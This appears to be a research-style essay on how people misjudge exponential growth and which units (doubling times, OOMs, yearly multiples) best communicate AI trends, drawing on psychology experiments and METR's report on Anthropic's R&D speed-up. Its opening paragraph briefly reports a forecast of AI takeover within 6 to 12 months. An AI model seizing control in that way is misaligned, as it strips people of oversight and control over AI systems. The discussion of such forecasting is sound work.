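World output may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to thezvi, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI would progress very rapidly, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Such a takeover could happen while the world economy was still growing at close to its usual pace, before either of the two doublings had occurred. The definition could not yet classify that takeoff as slow or fast.

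## Which growth figures people understand, and which to report

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people read growth figures, and their results only partly support Sevilla's claim that doubling times are unintuitive. People underestimate exponential growth in almost every format. But they do better with a doubling time than with a percentage growth rate, and better still when they are asked for a date rather than a quantity. The experiments below used epidemics, cars and made-up series of numbers rather than AI trends, and none tested OOMs per year.

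### How people extrapolate exponential growth

In a classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it.

A series of this kind might run 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe a simple formula for the answers people give instead. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people continue the series as if it were

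α · e^(β·b)

where α is close to 1. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, a person multiplies by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 400 instead of 22,026. Multiplying the growth rate by 0.2 is the same as making the doubling time five times too long. A longer series doesn't fix the problem, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates.

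The percentages from the 1975 study may be unreliable. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study "seriously flawed" and presents it as a reminder that experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth too. But later work using other methods also found the bias. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

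In these two studies the bias was clearly a mistake, because estimates could be checked against a correct continuation or a real record. A forecast that an AI trend will slow down can't be checked that way yet, and many real exponential trends do level off, so some of what looks like bias may be reasonable caution.

People extrapolate exponential growth more accurately when a chart's vertical axis is logarithmic than when it is linear. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extrapolated 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the axis was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, and came near the target when the axis was logarithmic. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) offers a likely reason. A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, and the study's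 521 participants extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

Inverting the quantity also helps. For example, a growing crime rate can be presented as a shrinking time between crimes. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, with 30 seconds for each of 21 problems. Some students predicted the value five years after the last number, and their median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. For the series above, that implies an answer of around 10, when the correct one is 3. This is much closer, even in relative terms, than 400 is to 22,026. About a quarter of these students were essentially right.

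The other students had to say when the series would reach a given level, and they did better still. The correct year was always 1980, and even a student three-quarters of the way down the ranking answered 1980 or 1982.

AI forecasters already have falling series like this, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance or the price of running a model of fixed ability. The 1977 results suggest that people may extend these more accurately than the equivalent rising series, though the students saw only numbers and had no opinions about where a technology was heading.

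### Doubling times against percentages

The most direct test of doubling times took place in Switzerland in March 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 university students about a country with 974 infections. In a fast scenario, infections grew 26% a day, doubling every 3 days and reaching a million in 30 days. In a slow scenario, they grew 9% a day, doubling every 8 days and reaching about 13,000 in 30 days.

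Each student saw the growth either as a percentage or as a doubling time. Half the students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long cases would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked all the students not to use calculators. The table shows the share of students who underestimated growth, and the median answer with the correct answer in brackets.

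| Growth given as | Question | Too low, fast growth | Median, fast growth | Too low, slow growth | Median, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 (999,253) | 65% | 5,000 (12,923) |
| Doubling time | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 (997,376) | 41% | 15,000 (13,105) |
| Percentage | Days until a million cases | 42% | 30 (30) | 54% | 90 (80) |
| Doubling time | Days until a million cases | 21% | 30 (30) | 28% | 80 (80) |

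For the questions about days, "too low" means that a student underestimated growth and so gave too long a time. Stating growth as a doubling time reduced the share of such errors by 21 to 26 percentage points in every comparison. Asking for a time instead of a number of cases reduced it by almost 50 points when growth was fast, but by only about 12 when it was slow.

The numbers in the experiment probably made doubling times look somewhat better than they would in everyday use. A million is almost exactly ten doublings from 974, so anyone who knows that ten doublings make a factor of about 1,000 can get both waiting times by multiplying 3 or 8 by ten. The slow scenario was less convenient for the question about cases, because 30 days contain 3.75 doublings of 8 days, but doubling times still helped there. The median answer of 15,000 is close to what four doublings would give, so many students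 may have rounded 3.75 up to four.

The students were well educated, though Schonger and Sele excluded those in science, technology and mathematics. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second analysis of the same data, reports that their median age was 23 and that law, medicine and architecture were the most common subjects. Most participants also knew about the bias, but they still made the same mistake themselves. Among those who estimated cases, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that other people's answers would be too low.

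Students did worst when asked how much difference slower growth would make, a question that comes up constantly in AI policy. They were asked how many infections the country would avoid within 30 days by moving from the fast scenario to the slow one. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 when growth was given as percentages and 82,000 when it was given as doubling times. Even with doubling times, 87% of students answered too low.

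The students' answers were too low even compared with their own other estimates. Each student also estimated the total infections under fast and slow growth, and the difference between those totals is the number of infections avoided. Among students who were asked about avoided infections first, a regression in the 2021 analysis estimated that their answers were 37% of that difference when growth was given as percentages, and only 14% when it was given as doubling times. Doubling times helped people follow one trend but did little to help them estimate the difference between two.

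Students who were asked how much time the slower growth would gain did far better. The correct answer was 50 days, and the median answer was 60 days when growth was given as percentages and 50 when it was given as doubling times. By analogy, a proposal to slow the growth of training compute would be easier to judge from the delay it would cause than from the number of FLOP it would prevent.

Schonger and Sele suggest that policymakers consider requiring lenders and others to disclose doubling times. They also recommend that readers convert percentages with the "rule of 72", which estimates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. The rule works fairly well at 26% daily growth, where it gives 2.8 days instead of 3, but it fails at the rates common in AI for the same reason as the rule of 70.

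People also need help to use a doubling time well. Lammers and colleagues gave participants the doubling time of coronavirus cases, and many still underestimated later case numbers. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, they reduced the bias by leading people through the estimate in small arithmetical steps. An AI forecast could provide similar steps by listing the level after each doubling.

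### Miles per gallon and minutes per mile

A doubling time is the reciprocal of a growth rate, and people often treat reciprocals as if they were on a linear scale. The best-known case is the miles-per-gallon (MPG) illusion. Improving a car from 12 to 14 MPG saves 119 gallons over 10,000 miles, while improving one from 28 to 40 MPG saves 107, although the gain in MPG is six times as large.

Richard Larrick and Jack Soll demonstrated the illusion in 2008. They asked 77 college students to rank five changes of car by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the increase in MPG, and 1% ranked them correctly. On average, the students put a change from 34 to 50 MPG first, although a change from 18 to 28 MPG would save twice as much fuel.

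In another study, 171 adults chose between two upgrades for a town's vehicles, half of which got 15 MPG and half 34. Replacing the first group with 19-MPG vehicles would save 14,035 gallons a year, and replacing the second with 44-MPG vehicles would save 6,684. Only 25% of people chose the better plan when they saw MPG alone, compared with 64% when they also saw gallons per 100 miles. American fuel economy labels now show fuel used per distance as well as MPG, though less prominently, according to Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency*. It says MPG is still the better unit for a driver who wants to know whether there is enough fuel left to get home.

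Drivers make the same kind of error about speed, known as the time-saving bias. When asked which road improvement would save more time, people preferred raising the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over raising it from 30 to 40 km/h, although the second saves more. Peer and Gamliel (2013), in *Pace yourself*, tried to correct this bias with a speedometer that also showed pace, the number of minutes needed to cover 10 miles or 10 kilometers.

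| Task | Correct with speed only | Correct with pace added |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by speeding up from 20 mph | 24% | 43% |
| Time saved by speeding up from 50 mph | 14% | 28% |
| Speed needed to cover 10 miles in a given time | 49% | 80% |
| Time saved by speeding up from 40 km/h | 25% | 43% |
| Time saved by speeding up from 100 km/h | 54% | 74% |

The first two rows come from a study of 91 American drivers, the third from a study of 68 more, and the last two from a study of 112 Israeli students. Pace figures improved answers in all five tasks, but most answers were still wrong in three of them. They made no difference when the 91 drivers estimated how long a 30-mile trip would take. Nearly a quarter of those with pace figures gave the times for 10 miles, apparently copying the numbers off the dial without multiplying by three. The samples were small, and Peer and Gamliel excluded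 between 13% and 28% of participants for answers that made no sense, such as a longer trip at a higher speed.

The basic bias is well established. *When two wrongs make a right* (Gamliel and Pe'er, 2021) lists studies that found it in a driving simulator, among taxi drivers, and in judgments about factory output and patients' waiting times. The paper's own experiment, with 1,008 Americans, showed that putting options side by side makes the bias worse. People who saw two Internet upgrades together would pay $10.85 a month to go from 25 to 50 megabits per second and about twice as much, $22.09, to go from 25 to 100. People who saw only one upgrade would pay $14.24 for the slower connection or $17.60 for the faster one, a difference of 24%. The faster connection saves 50% more time than the slower one, so seeing both options moved people's prices further from the right ratio.

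### What carries over to AI forecasts

A doubling time is a pace (the time per doubling), while doublings per year measure speed. The driving and fuel experiments suggest that neither is better for every purpose, because each produces the illusion when the question calls for the other.

As the AI Futures Project's revisions showed, the same cut in months adds far more growth when the doubling time is already short. Doublings per year are therefore the better figure for a reader who wants to know how much more something will grow in a fixed period, such as a year. The doubling time is safer for a reader who wants to know how soon something will reach a fixed target, such as thousandfold growth, which takes ten doublings. Going from 1 doubling a year to 1.5 brings that date forward by 40 months, while going from 3 to 4 brings it forward by only 10, although the second change looks twice as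 large.

The MPG and driving studies apply to AI forecasting only by analogy, because they didn't involve compounding. The epidemic experiment did, so it is closer to AI forecasting. Its four formats are easy to restate for training compute, which grows 400% a year and so doubles every 5.2 months. The format that misled the most students becomes "Training compute grows 400% a year. How much larger will it be in three years?" (125 times). The format that misled the fewest becomes "Training compute doubles every 5.2 months. When will it be a thousand times larger?" (in a little over four years).

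The students in the Swiss experiment knew the growth rate exactly and only had to work out its consequences, whereas readers of AI forecasts face uncertain rates and trends that may change. Readers also need to know what the doubled quantity means. That is clear for infections, but a doubling of METR's time horizon is easy to mistake for a doubling of ability. The experiment also compared doubling times only with percentages, so it provides no evidence about yearly multiples or OOMs, which were the main alternatives when AI forecasters debated which figure to use.

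### OOMs, doublings or yearly multiples

In his 2023 post, Sevilla proposed that forecasters report orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, which are easy to add and suit thresholds written as powers of ten. He acknowledged that the unit was uncommon and that researchers and policymakers struggled to understand it. He saw this as a missed opportunity and asked readers which unit they would choose.

Christiano agreed that change per unit of time is easier to work with than time per unit of change, but he weakly preferred doublings per year to OOMs per year. One doubling a year is already fast growth, so typical AI trends come out as small numbers above 1 instead of fractions of an OOM. English also has a word for doubling but none for growing tenfold, and he thought the arithmetic was easier with doublings. He allowed that OOMs might still be the better choice if factors of ten are much more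 intuitive than factors of two, especially for policymakers and perhaps even for machine-learning researchers, who often write large numbers in scientific notation.

Whether doublings or orders of magnitude (OOMs) are easier to understand depends on how people express the threshold. The gap from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP is obviously 5 OOMs, but few people would know that it is 16.6 doublings. The gap from a one-hour time horizon to a 32-hour one is easier to recognize as five doublings than as 1.5 OOMs. People can convert between the two units without a calculator, because ten doublings are a factor of 1,024, or almost exactly 3 OOMs.

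Another commenter suggested giving a yearly multiple with a longer-run one beside it, such as "1.4x per year, or 28x per decade". Readers then don't have to do the compounding themselves, which most participants in the experiments got wrong. For AI, the longer period would need to be less than a decade. At 5× a year, training compute would grow almost 10 million-fold in a decade, and reporting that number could suggest that someone expects the trend to last that long. The three-year multiple is 125, which is easier to picture and requires a weaker assumption about how long the trend will last.

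The same commenter objected that very few people would correctly interpret a fraction of an OOM. Epoch AI had recently used "0.1 OOMs" in a headline. An increase of 0.1 OOMs is growth of 26%, the same as one day's growth in Schonger and Sele's fast scenario, but a reader could easily take it for 10% or for hardly any growth. The commenter thought whole numbers such as "2 OOMs" would be much clearer.

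Sevilla replied that Epoch AI's dashboard already used yearly multiples by default, and he agreed that the public would understand them better. But he said that multiplying in one's head is hard, and that thinking in logarithms "puts you in the right frame of mind". For example, he said that GPT-4 had 100 times the training compute of GPT-3, which makes it sound as if it should be 100 times better, while "2 OOMs more compute" (orders of magnitude) gives a better idea of the improvement to expect. He added that he might be wrong about this, but that yearly multiples were better than doubling times either way.

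He is probably right that "100 times" invites the wrong conclusion, and "2 OOMs" avoids that. But readers learn little from either figure unless they know how much better a model gets with each OOM of compute, which has to be measured by experiment.

The two sides of this debate also partly had different readers in mind. Sevilla's example of effective compute requires adding several growth rates together, which nobody in the experiments had to do. OOMs or doublings per year are clearly better for this. But his example ends with a waiting time of five years, and Schonger and Sele's students understood waiting times best. A forecaster can therefore add the rates in OOMs and report the result to the public as a waiting time.

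### Where percentages fail

Sevilla also considered percentage growth, which economists use for quantities such as national income. Percentages add only when they are small, and a little algebra shows why. If one factor grows by a fraction a and another by a fraction b, their product grows by

(1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab

Adding two growth percentages leaves out their product. At 3% each, the product is 0.09%, which rarely matters. At 200% each, it is 400%, as large as their sum.

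| Growth of each factor | Sum of the percentages | Actual growth of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 6.09% |
| 20% | 40% | 44% |
| 50% | 100% | 125% |
| 100% | 200% | 300% |
| 200% | 400% | 800% |

In the last row each factor triples every year, so the product grows 9-fold a year. A forecaster who added the percentages would get 5-fold growth and a doubling time of 5.2 months instead of 3.8. After three years they would predict 125-fold growth instead of 729-fold, an almost sixfold error. Sevilla noted in a footnote that the approximation breaks down above 100%, and Christiano called percentages terrible for rates above 50%.

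Converting between periods causes the same trouble. Growth of 400% a year is about 14% a month, not the 33% you get by dividing by 12.

People also misread large percentages. A 200% increase is a tripling, but when Sevilla said that model size had increased by 200%, some listeners thought it had doubled. Readers could make the same mistake with the "over 200%" a year that O'Neill and colleagues gave for the growth of METR's time horizon, and think the doubling time was twelve months instead of seven. A reader who took 400% annual growth in training compute to mean 4× a year, rather than 5×, would expect 64-fold growth in three years instead of 125-fold.

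Percentage declines have the opposite problem, since nothing can fall by more than 100%. If the price of a fixed amount of computation falls 90% in a year, a dollar buys 10 times as much; if it falls 95%, a dollar buys 20 times as much. The two figures look nearly the same, but the second means an extra doubling every year. People extend falling series fairly well when they see the actual prices, but a percentage decline can hide most of the change.

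### How Epoch AI and METR report growth

Epoch AI's dashboard lets readers choose between yearly multiples, doubling times and orders of magnitude per year, but switching units can change the impression a trend makes. A larger number means faster growth in every unit except doubling time, where it means slower growth.

The units also suggest different degrees of precision. The dashboard's 0.7 OOM a year for training compute is rounded to one decimal place, so it could be anything from 4.5× to 5.6× a year, or from 89-fold to 178-fold growth over three years. The doubling time of 5.2 months looks far more exact, but its decimal means very little, because Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year corresponds to doubling times from 6.0 months down to 4.6. Yearly multiples, however, exaggerate changes of pace, as METR's January revision showed.

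For model capabilities, the dashboard uses points per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The current pace is 14, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before they answer. Points per year are easy to calculate with. A 28-point gain takes two years at the current pace, which is 2.3 times the pace for models that don't reason. But readers can't tell from the number what a model 28 points higher could do.

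METR used another kind of figure in its report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026. It reported a doubling of pace on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Its researchers had studied internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

That range was a judgment based on all their evidence. They also had a narrower statistical estimate, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR described this as about two years of historical progress in one year. At that pace, progress that used to take a year now takes 6.3 months, with a range of 4.3 to 8 months.

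Growth can be reported as a multiple of its past rate, which works for an index that has no doubling time but leaves out what the past rate was. Twice the past rate could mean a doubling time that falls from 14 months to 7 or from 4 months to 2, so readers cannot calculate a date from the multiple alone.

The speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace is 20% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9× to 1.6×. News reports made the baseline less clear. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Taken literally, that means November 2025, which falls in the fast period, not the slower one METR used for comparison.

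The answer also depends on which models are included. Anthropic estimated about 1.7× in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and thezvi attributes the rise to 1.9× to newer models that Anthropic had not released. If progress is still speeding up, an average since October 2025 understates the pace in October 2026. But METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

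Multiples of different things can look comparable when they aren't. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. The Indian Express gives this as an average and Infobae as a maximum. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. A reader who saw only "12×" and "1.9×" could easily think two groups had measured the same thing and disagreed.

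The most serious limitation is missing evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR said the public version lacks most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. The multiple is therefore much less reliable as a forecast for the next year than as a description of the past one.

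### Matching the unit to the question

The table lists a suggested unit for each of four common questions, using figures for training compute and METR's estimate for Anthropic. For the public, it pairs a doubling time with a multiple over a few years, so readers don't have to compound the growth themselves.

| Question | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do several factors grow together? | OOMs or doublings per year | 0.54 for spending plus 0.17 for chip performance per dollar makes 0.71 OOM a year |
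| When will a quantity reach a threshold? | Doubling time | A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, or 52 months at 5.2 months each |
| How does one period compare with another? | Ratio of growth rates, with the baseline stated | 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| What should the public know? | Doubling time, with a multiple over a few years | Doubles about every five months, which would make it 125 times larger in three years |
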